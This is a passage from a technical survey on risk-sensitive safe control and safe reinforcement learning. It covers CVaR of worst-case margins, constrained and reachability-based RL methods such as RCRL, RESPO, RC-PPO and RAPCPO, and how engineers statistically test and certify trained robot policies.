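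The measure uses the maximum because the damage often depends on the peak. *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (Chapman, Fauß and Smith, 2021) gives the example of stormwater, where the highest water level indicates how far a flood spreads and how much flow the pipes downstream must carry. A sum would give 20 steps of a 0.1-foot overflow the same score as one step of a 2-foot overflow. But the maximum doesn't measure duration, so a flood that lasts all day scores no worse than a five-minute flood with the same peak.

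### Why a simple recursion fails

The best action can depend on the worst margin so far. Suppose one action leads to a violation of 2 for certain, and another leads to a violation of 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise none. If the robot has had no violation so far, the average worst margin is 2 for the first action and 0.4 for the second, so the second is better. If it has already had a violation of 3, the averages are 3 and 3.1, and the first is better. A recursion based only on the current state has to choose the same action in both cases. CVaR adds a further difficulty, as it does for returns, because the algorithm can't determine in advance which runs will end up in the tail.

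The 2019 method replaces the maximum with a sum. It charges a cost proportional to e^(m h(s)) at every step, where m is a large constant, so that the highest margin dominates the total. The quantity

(1/m) ln( e^(m h(s₀)) + … + e^(m h(s_N)) )

is never below the worst margin and exceeds it by at most ln(N + 1)/m. With 48 steps and m = 10, the excess is at most 0.39. This substitution errs on the side of caution.

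The next step, minimising the CVaR of the sum, is less certain. The method includes the current risk level in the state, and the 2019 paper conjectures that this is correct but leaves the proof to later work. Hau and colleagues later showed that this shortcut can fail when an algorithm uses it to choose a policy. When it fails, it underestimates the risk, so the computed set could include states that don't belong in it.

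### A pond that is too small

Chapman and colleagues tested the 2019 method on a stormwater pond that overflows at a depth of 5 feet. A controller opens or closes the drain every five minutes for four hours. Runoff arrives at one of ten rates, averaging 12.2 cubic feet per second, based on simulations of a synthetic storm. Without a drain, runoff at the average rate would fill the pond to 6.2 feet.

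The calculation covered 594 combinations of water level and tail level and took about three hours on a laptop. For most tail levels, the risk-adjusted overflow was at least 0.25 feet even if the pond started empty, so the researchers concluded that the pond was probably undersized. They capped the water level at 6.5 feet, so the calculated overflow could not exceed 1.5 feet, however bad the storm.

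They also compared the computed values with 100,000 simulated runs from each grid point. The largest disagreement was a factor of about 20 in the exponential cost, equivalent to 0.3 feet of water, and it was on the cautious side. But this test could not reveal the flaw in the shortcut, which appears only when the best action changes with the risk level. In this example, the drain never keeps up with the runoff, so the best policy is always to leave it open.

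### A quick bound and an exact answer

Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, removed the conjecture by proving an upper bound:

CVaR_α(H) ≤ (1/m) ln( (1/α) E[ e^(m h(s₀)) + … + e^(m h(s_N)) ] )

The proof replaces the maximum with the same exponential sum as before. It then uses the facts that the CVaR of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the CVaR, and that the CVaR of a nonnegative quantity is at most its average divided by α.

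The remaining term is the average of a sum of costs, which ordinary Bellman backups can minimise without adding to the state. Since α appears only as a divisor, one calculation covers every tail level. Every approximation raises the estimated risk, so any state whose estimate is within the limit is in the true safe set, apart from errors introduced by the grid.

The bound can be loose. If the worst margin is 10 in 5% of runs and 0 in the rest, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 5, but the bound with m = 1 is 9.3, even if the sum has only one term. Tuning m can't bring the bound below the EVaR of the worst margin, which is 8.9 here. In a test with two stormwater tanks, the approximate set contained between 66% and 84% of the starting levels that were safe in simulations of the same policy. A better policy might make more levels safe, so the true shortfall could be larger.

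The exact method in Chapman, Fauß and Smith's paper works like the running-total method for static CVaR, but it adds the running maximum M, the worst margin so far, to the state instead of a running sum. For each trial threshold z, the algorithm finds the policy with the lowest expected excess of M over z. It can solve for the different thresholds in parallel, and the same solutions work for every α and every r.

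The researchers used both methods to compare four designs for a stormwater system. Two tanks share a valve, and water above 3 feet in one or 4 feet in the other spills into a sewer that also carries sewage. The simulated storm lasted an hour. The table shows how much each design change enlarged the set of safe starting water levels when the tolerated severity was 1 foot.

| Change to the system | Exact, α = 0.99 | Bound, α = 0.99 | Exact, α = 0.005 | Bound, α = 0.005 |
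|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump in place of the valve | 93% | 260% | 310% | 510% |
| Second tank 20% larger | 34% | 93% | 110% | 190% |
| Extra drain for the first tank | 8% | 7% | 6% | 7% |

The bound ranked the designs correctly but exaggerated the benefit of the pump and the larger tank. Computing it took about ten minutes per design on a laptop, while the exact calculation for all four designs took 54 hours on 30 processor cores with unoptimised code. Chapman and colleagues therefore recommend using the bound to screen many designs and the exact method for the few that remain. The case for spending money on an upgrade also depends on α. The pump roughly doubled the safe set at α = 0.99 and made it ten times as large at α = 0.00005.

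### Limiting the distance at every step

An easier approach is to limit the severity at each step separately. *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Samuelson and Yang, 2018) measures a violation by the distance from the state to the safe set, which is 0 inside it. The controller minimises an expected cost while, at every step, keeping the CVaR of the next state's distance at or below a limit δ. Here α is the confidence level, so α = 0.9 refers to the worst 10% of outcomes. An ordinary backward recursion solves the problem, and the states from which some policy can meet the limit at every step form a "risk-constrained safe set".

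The guarantee weakens as the run gets longer. Suppose a robot violates the safety limit by 1 with probability 0.05 at each step, independently. The CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.5 at every step, which satisfies a CVaR limit of 0.5. But 64% of 20-step runs contain a violation, and the CVaR of the worst margin over the run is 1. Samuelson and Yang prove that the state stays within δ of the safe set throughout T steps with probability at least (1 − α)^T. For ten steps at α = 0.1, this lower bound is 35%.

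One test of the method used a warehouse that should hold between 0 and 100 units of stock. Tightening δ raised the expected cost and reduced the range of acceptable starting stocks. Some of this caution came from the recursion, which required stock to stay at a level from which the controller could meet all later limits, even after the highest demand in the sample. The recursion therefore reintroduced a worst-case requirement alongside the CVaR.

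### Risk measures in barrier functions

A control barrier function gives engineers a test for one step at a time. It is a function b(s) that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and the controller may not let it shrink too quickly. Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty*, put a risk measure into this test:

CVaR_α(b(s′)) ≥ c × b(s), with c between 0 and 1

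Here CVaR is the average of the lowest fraction α of the values of b, since low values are bad. If b = 2, c = 0.8 and α = 0.1, then b must average at least 1.6 over the worst tenth of next states. A safety filter checks each action the main controller proposes and replaces any that fails with the closest action that passes. This needs only a small optimisation at each step, which a robot can solve while it moves.

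Someone has to supply a suitable b, and distance alone won't do. In the paper's test, a cart carrying a pole has to stay behind a line, and b takes its speed into account. For a cart moving towards the line,

b = 2 × (maximum braking) × (distance to the line) − speed²

The robots sliding towards the platform's edge have 3 metres left and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. At 2 metres per second, b is 2, and the positive sign correctly indicates that the robot can stop in time. At 3 metres per second, b is −3, and the negative sign correctly indicates that it can't. Reachability analysis computes this distinction, but a barrier function must be defined with it already built in.

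Singletary and colleagues prove that if the condition holds at every step, the nested risk of b stays at or above zero. This does not limit the worst margin of the run. At the boundary, for example, the condition with α = 0.1 allows an action that leads to b = −1 with probability 0.05 and b = +1 otherwise, and the robot could take that chance repeatedly.

### When severity is worth the computation

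Measuring severity is unnecessary if every violation is equally bad. For example, if any fall destroys a robot, its owner needs to know only the probability of falling. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) takes this approach. Its algorithm uses an exponential risk measure, but applies it to the long-run rate at which the system survives inside its safe set, so it treats all exits from that set alike.

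Measuring severity is most useful when small violations are unavoidable and large ones are disastrous, or when nobody knows exactly where the limit lies. Wang and Chapman give the example of vehicles that can no longer avoid a collision, so the aim is to reduce the forces on the passengers. Similarly, a city may be unable to afford ordinary drainage designed for the worst conceivable storm, but it can still decide how much flooding to accept in the worst 1% of cases.

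A short calculation can show whether the full analysis is necessary. If h is 0 in safe states, a violation has probability p and its size never exceeds d, then the CVaR is at most pd/α. With p = 0.001, d = 2 feet and α = 0.05, it is at most 0.04 feet, so an engineer who tolerates half a foot doesn't need the full analysis. The margin must also reflect harm. CVaR counts a 2-foot flood as twice as bad as a 1-foot flood, so if the deeper flood does ten times the damage, the designer should measure damage instead of depth.

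### Learning severity from samples

Recent learned methods cover parts of this problem. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses PPO to train agents with a CVaR limit on a graded quantity, the robot's speed. In its navigation tasks, however, a violation is either 0 or 1. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits the CVaR of the cost accumulated over an episode and applies reachability analysis only after training. Pan and colleagues observe that CVaR methods usually measure accumulated returns. An accumulated cost mixes the size of a violation with its duration, so it can't replace the worst margin.

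The running maximum offers a direct route, similar to the step-by-step reward of Muni and colleagues. With M in the state and z fixed, an algorithm can charge the agent whenever M rises:

cost = max(M′ − z, 0) − max(M − z, 0)

Here M′ is the new running maximum. If z = 0.5 and the margins are 0, 1, 0.8 and 2, the charges after the first state are 0.5, 0 and 1. They add up to 1.5, the amount by which the worst margin exceeds z. For larger systems, Chapman, Fauß and Smith suggest learning approximations of the value function as future work.

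The tail of the cost distribution would still be hard to estimate. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that sample estimates of CVaR become unstable when the permitted probability of a violation is very low. Their alternative estimator stays stable when costs are frequent, but it is used to limit the probability of exceeding a cost budget and does not measure how far the cost exceeds it.

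## Maximising reward while staying safe

Suppose the robot's owner accepts a fall in at most 1% of trips. At the start of each trip, the robot takes the ledge with probability q and otherwise keeps to the road. Its overall probability of falling on a trip is 0.05q, and its average return is 6 + q. The 1% limit allows q to be at most 0.2, which gives an average return of 6.2. Moving from the road to the ledge adds 1 point of return and 0.05 to the probability of a fall, so the exchange rate is 20 points per unit of fall probability.

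An engineer might try to get this behaviour with a fixed penalty of λ points per fall, on top of the −50 already in the return. The robot then maximises

6 + q − 0.05λq

If λ is below 20, the best choice is q = 1 and the robot falls in 5% of trips. If λ is above 20, the best choice is q = 0, and the owner gets 0.2 points less than the limit allows. At exactly 20, every value of q scores 6, so maximising the score does not single out q = 0.2.

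### A limit on average cost

A constrained MDP states the limit directly:

maximise E[return] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here C is a separate cost, which is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, and d is 0.01. Most algorithms handle the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight λ that they adjust during training. They alternate between two steps:

1. Improve the policy, using the reward minus λ times the cost.
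2. Measure the average cost and replace λ with max(0, λ + η(average cost − d)), where η is a step size.

This saves the designer from guessing the exchange rate. While the robot takes the ledge, its average cost is 0.04 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.04η per round. Once λ passes 20, the robot switches to the road, and λ falls by 0.01η per round until the ledge is the better choice again. Over many rounds, the robot takes the ledge a fifth of the time, which gives exactly the right averages. But in each round its policy takes only one of the two routes, so under the policy the engineer saves at the end, the robot falls on either 5% of trips or none.

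Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same problem also arises in a monitoring task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either site, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. The agent solves the task by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability at every step. No fixed weighting of the three rewards singles out that policy. If the rewards are weighted equally, every policy gets the same total. With any other weights, the policy that maximises the total spends too little time at one or more of the three places.

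To fix this, they make λ part of the state, train one policy for all values of λ, and keep updating λ after deployment. They prove that the agent then meets its requirements in the long run, and that its average reward falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks as η does. At the junction, a robot that updates λ after every trip would take the ledge until it fell, after 20 trips on average, and then take the road for about 80 trips. That is one fall per hundred trips, as the owner asked, but the risk on each ledge trip is still 5%. An owner who wants every trip to carry at most a 1% risk needs a different constraint.

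If d is set to zero to try to rule out failures altogether, λ can rise but never fall, because an average cost can never be below zero. Ganai and colleagues tried a zero budget with a PPO agent on simulated robot tasks. The agent had few violations, but its reward was close to zero.

A better update rule can make λ easier to control. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a PID rule, a standard control-engineering method that responds to the current excess, its running total and its trend. Their cost comes from a reachability critic trained on recordings of extreme driving, so it accounts for collisions and skids that are still some way off. In simulation and with a real vehicle on slippery surfaces, their agent reached its goal more often than the baselines and kept larger safety margins,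 although the constraint still applies to an average.

### Putting the remaining budget in the state

A designer can replace the limit on average cost with a penalty that applies only when the agent exceeds its cost budget. The remaining budget becomes part of the state, much like the running total for static CVaR. Sauté RL (2022) uses a fixed penalty once the budget is gone, while *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* makes the penalty proportional to the cost.

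Suppose the budget is 25 and every step in a hazard has a cost of 1. Ignoring discounting, the agent is not penalised for the first 25 such steps, then is penalised 26λ for the 26th and λ for each later one. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) criticises this sudden jump but considers the scheme more principled than an arbitrary fixed penalty.

The proportional version comes with a rule for choosing λ. Let R\* be the best average return without any limit and R₀ the best return of a policy that never breaks the limit. To keep the probability of a violation at or below α, it is enough that

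λ ≥ (R\* − R₀) / (αc)

where c is the total cost at which a run counts as a violation. At the junction R\* is 7, R₀ is 6, c is 1 and α is 0.01, so a penalty of 100 is enough. The reasoning is simple. A robot that fell in more than 1% of trips would lose more than 1 point in penalties, and the ledge can't earn it more than 1 point extra.

This guarantee limits the risk but doesn't ensure that the policy is the best one within the limit. With a penalty of 100, the robot never takes the ledge and earns 6 instead of 6.2. The designer also needs to know R\* and R₀, or at least a bound on the gap between them, before training starts.

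### A limit in every state

Drivers have to keep a safe distance from other cars all the time, and a good average distance over the journey is no substitute. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replace the average cost with the Hamilton-Jacobi value V_h, the worst margin that the policy will meet from a given state. Their method, RCRL, has a different aim in each part of the state space:

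- In the feasible set, maximise the expected return while keeping V_h(s) ≤ 0.
- Everywhere else, minimise V_h(s).

RCRL can earn more reward than a purely safe policy. For example, the robot approaching the edge of a platform can brake at 1 metre per second squared. A policy that only minimises V_h would brake at once, wherever the robot was. If the reward is for speed, RCRL lets the robot travel at up to 2.45 metres per second when it is 3 metres from the edge and up to 1.41 when it is 1 metre away. The robot has to take the safest action only at the boundary of the feasible set.

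Since the limit applies to every state, one multiplier is not enough. RCRL trains a neural network that outputs a multiplier λ(s) for each state, and looks for a policy that maximises

average over starting states of V(s) − λ(s)V_h(s)

while the multiplier network pushes the other way. In a feasible state, λ(s) can settle at a finite value. In a state where every policy fails, V_h(s) stays positive and λ(s) keeps rising until it hits a cap set by the designer. By then the safety term outweighs the reward, so the policy simply limits the damage. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to know the feasible set in advance. The critics learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest of all. Under this ordering and several idealised conditions, including a finite number of states, Yu and colleagues prove convergence to a locally best policy.

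In one experiment, RCRL controlled a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a circle while staying between two heights. Part of the circle lay outside the permitted band, so following it exactly was unsafe. Over five training runs, RCRL ended with no violations and followed the circle closely wherever it could. A version of the same algorithm with a barrier function was equally safe but only flew horizontally, because it classed nearly every state with vertical speed as unsafe. An agent with a limit on average cost and one with a fixed penalty earned more reward, but both broke the height limits. On the larger Safety Gym tasks, where the robots sensed their surroundings with lidar, RCRL satisfied the constraints best and earned similar or higher rewards than the barrier-function methods.

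The barrier function's poor result is partly due to its hand-picked settings. The result still shows how much reward an agent loses when its estimate of the feasible set is too small. In their 2024 survey, Ganai and colleagues identify finding the largest feasible set as the main difficulty in solving the RCRL problem.

RCRL assumes that nothing is random. On the ledge, averaging again understates the danger. The 5% risk of a fall raises the value of N only from −1 to about −0.9, so the robot treats the ledge as safe and takes it on every trip. A worst-case constraint would rule out the ledge, but in a noisy environment it might also rule out nearly every other state.

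### Fewer failures during training

RCRL also explores the boundary of the feasible set instead of staying well inside it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this causes more violations early in training. These violations are a serious concern on a real robot, though they matter little in a simulator.

*Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) adds a second policy, the shield, which is trained only to keep the agent safe. The agent learns a model of the environment, and the safety critic learns a distribution of worst margins that reflects the model's errors. If a high quantile of that distribution is above zero for the main policy's action, the shield's action replaces it. After training, the agent instead searches along the line between the two actions for one that is safe but gives up less reward. In simulated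 control and navigation tasks, this method had far fewer violations during training than the baselines and earned similar returns.

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, separate the two jobs further. They first train a safety policy in simulation. A second policy then learns to reach goals, and the safety policy takes over whenever its critics predict trouble. They tried an adjustable multiplier while training the safety policy, but it made learning too unstable, so they fixed it at 100, which put the two critics' outputs on the same scale. A fixed weight is less of a problem here than at the junction, because the safety policy's reward also encourages safety and the two terms rarely conflict.

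### Weighting by the probability of violation

Ganai and colleagues designed their method, Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization (RESPO), for random environments. A critic estimates p(s), the probability that even the safest policy will violate the constraint from state s. RESPO uses it to blend two aims:

maximise (1 − p(s)) V(s) − p(s) V_c(s)

subject to V_c(s) = 0 wherever the agent can avoid violations. Here V_c is the expected total cost of future violations. In a safe state p is 0 and the agent pursues reward within the constraint. In a doomed state p is 1 and it only tries to reduce the damage. With a multiplier λ for the constraint, the policy update counts cost λ + p/(1 − p) times as heavily as reward. If λ = 2, that is 2.05 times at p = 0.05, 3 times at p = 0.5 and 11 times at p = 0.9.

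RESPO uses the total cost instead of RCRL's worst margin because the worst margin gives a weak training signal. Under RCRL, a robot that is bound to hit a wall hard gains nothing by avoiding smaller knocks on the way. RCRL also gives an agent outside the feasible set no firm incentive to return to it. Ganai and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments, minimising the total cost brings the agent back whenever a route exists, if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

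At the junction, p is 0, since the road never leads to a fall. RESPO's objective therefore requires the robot to take the road, for a return of 6. The objective has no setting for "at most a 1% chance of a fall", so an owner can't choose to accept some risk in exchange for more reward.

In practice the critic learns p from the agent's current policy rather than the safest one. The method relies on the policy becoming safe first, so that the two probabilities converge. If the critic learns too fast, its estimates settle on values that reflect the failures of an early, poor policy, and the agent gives up on states it could have handled. If it learns too slowly, the multiplier grows very large in the meantime. The researchers tried both a faster and a slower rate, and each made the agent overcautious and reduced its reward.

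The RESPO paper compares its method with eight others on six simulated tasks. RESPO earned the highest reward of the safety methods in most tasks, and where it came second, the top method had several times as many violations. In PointButton, a robot has to press the right buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, fixed hazards and the wrong buttons. RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO there but had more than three times as many violations.

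These tasks were stochastic and RCRL was built for deterministic ones, so the comparison shows the value of extending the idea to randomness but reveals little about how RCRL performs in its own setting. Several other baselines were designed to stay within a positive cost budget and generally did, so ranking them by how close they came to zero cost favours a method that aims for zero. In a further test, the researchers gave RCRL the new probability critic but kept its worst-margin value. Its total cost was very high, so replacing that value with total cost also matters.

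RESPO can also rank several constraints. In one test, two drones had to fly through a narrow tunnel without touching the walls, stay at least 0.5 metres apart and, if possible, within 0.8 metres of each other. The drones never hit a wall under RESPO, but did under the baseline methods. With RESPO, they usually kept the minimum distance, but broke the 0.8-metre limit in the middle of the flight, when one drone had to wait for the other.

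### Reaching a goal at the lowest cost

So far the goal has been part of the reward. A delivery drone, however, may be required to reach its goal safely and, subject to that, use as little battery as possible. Engineers usually combine the two in a single reward, with a bonus for arriving and a penalty for energy use.

A small example shows how this can fail. A drone can reach its goal in 4 steps at 2 units of energy per step, using 8 units in total, or in 10 steps at half a unit per step, using 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fast route scores higher if the arrival reward is above about 55, because the reward comes sooner. From a more distant starting point, the only route takes 30 steps at 2 units each, and staying put scores higher if the arrival reward is below about 70. No single arrival reward therefore makes the drone take the energy-saving route from the first starting point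 and also travel to the goal from the second.

So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the weighted sum. Their method, RC-PPO, adds two items to the state: a flag that records whether the robot has ever failed, and an energy allowance z that shrinks by the cost of each step. The robot succeeds only if it reaches the target with the flag clear and z at zero or above. Training has two phases:

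1. The algorithm starts each run with a random allowance, and learns a policy and a reachability value for every allowance in the range.
2. It makes the policy deterministic, refines the value, and searches for the smallest allowance from which the value still predicts success.

For the drone's first starting point, the search might try allowances of 8 units (enough), 4 (too little) and 6 (enough), and converge to 5. The policy for an allowance of 5 is the safe policy that needs the smallest allowance.

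On a set of simulated tasks, RC-PPO reached the goal about as often as the best baselines at up to 57% lower cost. It learned to swing a pendulum back and forth to build up momentum instead of forcing it upright. In a wind field, its quadrotor first moved downwind and reached the goal sooner, using less energy. To check whether the baselines just had bad settings, So and colleagues ran PPO over a grid of weights and limits, and RC-PPO gave a better combination of cost and success than any of them. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with one or two hand-picked settings, although the grid covered only PPO.

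If no policy can reach the goal within the allowance, RC-PPO can give a safe failure and a crash the same value, so training gives the robot no incentive to fail safely. The theory also assumes deterministic dynamics. RC-PPO still had the lowest cost when the researchers added noise to the controls, but in a noisy system an allowance that is enough for one run may be too small for the next.

### Lowest cost at a required probability

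Pan and colleagues extend the problem to random environments with a method called RAPCPO. The owner chooses p, the required probability of reaching the goal safely. The objective depends on whether any policy can achieve it from the current state:

- Where one can, minimise the expected cost while keeping the reach-avoid probability at or above p.
- Elsewhere, maximise the reach-avoid probability.

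At the junction, let the cost be the number of steps, which is 2 by the ledge and 5 on average by the road. With p = 0.9, the robot should always take the ledge. With p = 0.99, it should take the ledge on a fifth of trips, for an average of 4.4 steps per trip. This is the only reachability objective in this section that can express the owner's 1% limit.

The algorithm only approximates the objective. It uses the learned certificate, with the correction for discounting, to estimate the set of states where the current policy already meets p. Outside that set, each update raises the probability of success. Inside it, the algorithm calculates one change to the policy that would lower the cost and another that would raise the probability of success. If they conflict, it removes the part of each that works against the other, then adds them together. As a result, the policy usually becomes more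 reliable than p requires. The proof of convergence applies to this approximate objective and doesn't guarantee that the final policy meets p.

In the main experiments p was only 0.5. With the same number of training iterations, RAPCPO reached the goal safely in 78.5% of runs on PointGoal, against 62.3% for RC-PPO, and in 88.7% against 74.0% on FixedWing. Both tasks are deterministic, which is the setting RC-PPO was designed for. But RC-PPO has to learn a policy for every allowance, which probably takes longer, so equal training favours RAPCPO. In the main comparison RC-PPO had twice as many iterations, and RAPCPO still had the lowest cost on both tasks. More than a fifth of RAPCPO's runs on PointGoal were unsuccessful, and the success rate doesn't separate collisions from runs where the robot never reached the goal.

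Two baselines, Sauté RL and a method that limits the CVaR of the total cost, became so cautious that they seldom reached the goal. Methods that limited the average cost did much better. An agent can bring its worst-case cost down to zero and still do its task if only hazards incur a cost, but when every step uses energy, the surest way to limit the worst case is to do very little. This is a good reason not to put a CVaR limit on an unavoidable running cost.

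The budget made matters worse, because Pan and colleagues set each baseline's cost limit to RAPCPO's average cost. The CVaR baseline therefore had to keep the average of its worst runs below RAPCPO's average over all runs. RAPCPO itself would have failed that test unless its cost was the same in every run. The baselines also had a failure budget of zero, which had already driven reward close to zero in the RESPO experiments. The results show that these methods suit the task poorly as posed, but a fairer test would have varied the budget, as So and colleagues did.

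The researchers also varied p in the noisy Safety Hopper task. At p = 0 the robot hardly moved, so its cost stayed low but it seldom reached the goal. Between 0.1 and 0.7 it reached the goal reliably at a moderate extra cost. From 0.8 upwards the cost rose sharply and the success rate barely improved. Since even p = 0.1 produced a high success rate, p serves here as a tuning parameter and doesn't measure the robot's actual reliability.

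### When there are several safe actions

A robot heading straight for a pillar can pass on the left or the right. Most reinforcement learning policies choose actions from a bell-shaped distribution with a single peak. If the distribution covers both sides, the most likely action is to drive into the pillar. If it narrows to one side early in training, the robot may never discover that the other side is better.

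*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) instead uses a diffusion policy, which starts with a random action and refines it in a few steps (five in this paper), so it can produce several distinct groups of actions. Two learned critics guide the refinement. In states that the safety critic classifies as feasible, the policy moves towards actions with higher expected reward, provided that the critic rates them as safe. In infeasible states, it moves towards actions with a smaller worst violation. In one test, a simulated quadrotor reached its goal from nearly identical starting points, passing the obstacles on one side in some runs and on the other side in others.

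Li and colleagues ran the baselines themselves. The table shows two Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a robot earns reward for moving but incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. Each figure is an average over five training runs. CAL and ALGD limit the average cost to 25. RAC is a version of RCRL.

| Method | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
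| RESPO | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| CAL | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |
| RAC | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| ALGD | 49 | 6.5 | 2,695 | 42.0 |
| Safe Score Matching | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |

On HalfCheetah, Safe Score Matching had almost no violations and earned more reward than any method except RAC. Two of RAC's five runs broke the speed limit at almost every step, so its average doesn't represent either those runs or the other three. On Swimmer, ALGD and RAC earned more reward than Safe Score Matching while staying within the budget of 25, and an owner willing to accept a cost of 25 might prefer ALGD. CAL and ALGD aren't trained to reduce cost below the budget, so their higher cost partly reflects a looser target. RESPO trained for ten times as many steps as the other methods, so extra training doesn't explain Safe Score Matching's lead over it.

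On three flight-control tasks, the researchers also checked how often each method's policy failed from states that its own critic had classified as safe. On every task, CAL's critic wrongly classified more states as safe than any other method's. Safe Score Matching's safe predictions were the most accurate on two of the tasks. On the third, where the aircraft had to fly close to its height limits, RESPO's safe predictions were more accurate and covered more states.

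Safe Score Matching depends on its safety critic, which determines both when the policy may pursue reward and which actions it may consider. If the critic's error never exceeds ε, a designer can exclude unsafe states by accepting only values below −ε. Li and colleagues prove this, but they used a margin of zero in their experiments and acknowledge that nobody knows how to bound ε for a critic that is still learning. Their theory also assumes deterministic dynamics, and their critic, like RCRL's, would rate the ledge as safe.

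## Testing the trained agent

A trained agent's value function may estimate its probability of success at 0.99. An engineer can check that estimate by running the agent and counting failures, or by using a model of the environment to prove a bound on the probability.

### Counting failures

A robot that always takes the ledge falls in 5% of runs, so it has a 36% chance of completing 20 test runs without a fall. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. This is below 5% when f is above about 3/n, so n clean runs support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is under about 3/n. For 20 runs, the bound is about 15%. Showing that the rate is under 0.001 takes about 3,000 clean runs, and an owner who requires a 0.9999 probability of safety per trip needs about 30,000.

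Showing with 95% confidence that a robot's failure rate is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 runs if none fail and about 4,700 if one does. Even a robot with a failure rate of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. The engineer should therefore fix the number of runs and the permitted number of failures before the test starts.

Choosing among several policies by their test results weakens those results as evidence that the chosen policy is safe. Suppose training produces five policies that each fall in 5% of runs, and the engineer tests each one 20 times. With probability 0.89, at least one policy will not fall in any of its tests. The engineer therefore has to test the chosen policy again on new runs.

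### The tail and rare events

Tail measures need even more data. The second ledge from the discussion of risk measures has a fall probability of 0.005 and a return of −590 after a fall. Its CVaR at 1% is −290. The worst 1% of 1,000 runs is ten runs, and about five of those are falls. Each extra fall lowers the CVaR estimate by 60, so its standard deviation is 134. Reducing that to 13 takes 100,000 runs.

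In a simulator, the engineer can make rare events more common and then correct the estimate for the change. Suppose a gust hits the robot in one run in 1,000 and knocks it over half the time, for a failure rate of 0.0005. The engineer sets the simulator to produce a gust in half the runs and counts each fall as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a fall. A thousand runs then include about 250 falls, and the estimate has a standard error of about 5% of its value. Ordinary sampling would need about 670,000 runs for the same precision.

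The other 500 runs have no gust. If none ends in a fall, the engineer can conclude only that the robot falls in fewer than 0.6% of calm runs, a bound 12 times the estimated failure rate. Rare-event sampling gives precise estimates for the dangers the engineer has thought of, but finding others still takes a long ordinary test.

### Checking the values and the trade-off

The engineer first checks whether the learned values match what happens. They pick states across the whole space, including some the agent seldom visits, run the policy many times from each and group the results by the critic's prediction. Suppose the critic gives 200 states a probability of success above 0.98, and ten runs from each produce 100 failures in total. The actual success rate is 95%, so the critic's predictions are too high for the states it rates safest. In their survey, Ganai and colleagues list verifying learned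 values among the main challenges for reachability methods, because the theory's guarantees apply only to a valid solution of the equation.

Sampling noise and discounting can both make an accurate critic look inaccurate. With 20 runs per state and a true success probability of 0.5, chance alone adds 0.0125 to the average squared error. A discounted critic also predicts values below the undiscounted success rate, so the engineer should compare its predictions with the discounted rate.

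The engineer should next train agents at several settings of α or p and plot average return against violation rate. At the junction, every policy that always finishes lies on a straight line from 6 points with no falls to 7 points with falls in 5% of runs. A robot that stands still at J also never falls, but it scores 0. The plot shows it six points below the line, while a table of violation rates would rank it equal to one that takes the road. The engineer should also compare the p requested in training with the success rate achieved, since some methods use p only as a tuning parameter and the two can differ.

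Each point on the plot needs the number of runs and, beside the mean, a measure of the tail of the cost distribution, such as the average cost of the worst tenth of runs.

Then the engineer repeats the training with different random seeds. Three thousand runs of one trained agent without a failure give strong evidence about that agent but almost none about the next one that the same code produces. Five successful training runs out of five are consistent with a method that fails in up to 45% of training runs. An owner deploying one particular agent needs many tests of it, while a researcher recommending a training method needs many training runs.

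Finally, the engineer varies disturbances such as wind, friction and sensor noise beyond their training range to find out where the agent starts to fail. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated ground robot at eight noise levels, the highest with three times the variance of the lowest. Their method's violation rate rose with the noise, but more slowly than the rate of a method that ignored randomness, a difference that a test at one noise level would not have shown.

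### A proof instead of a sample

A certificate is a function whose existence proves a bound on the probability of failure. For random systems, the main kind is the reach-avoid supermartingale, which Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced. A supermartingale is a random quantity that never rises on average, like a gambler's money in a casino where the odds favour the house. To prove that a policy reaches the target before failing with probability at least p, the engineer needs a continuous function V of the state that meets four conditions:

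1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every starting state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) in the failure set.
4. Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), the average of V at the next step is lower than V by at least some fixed ε > 0.

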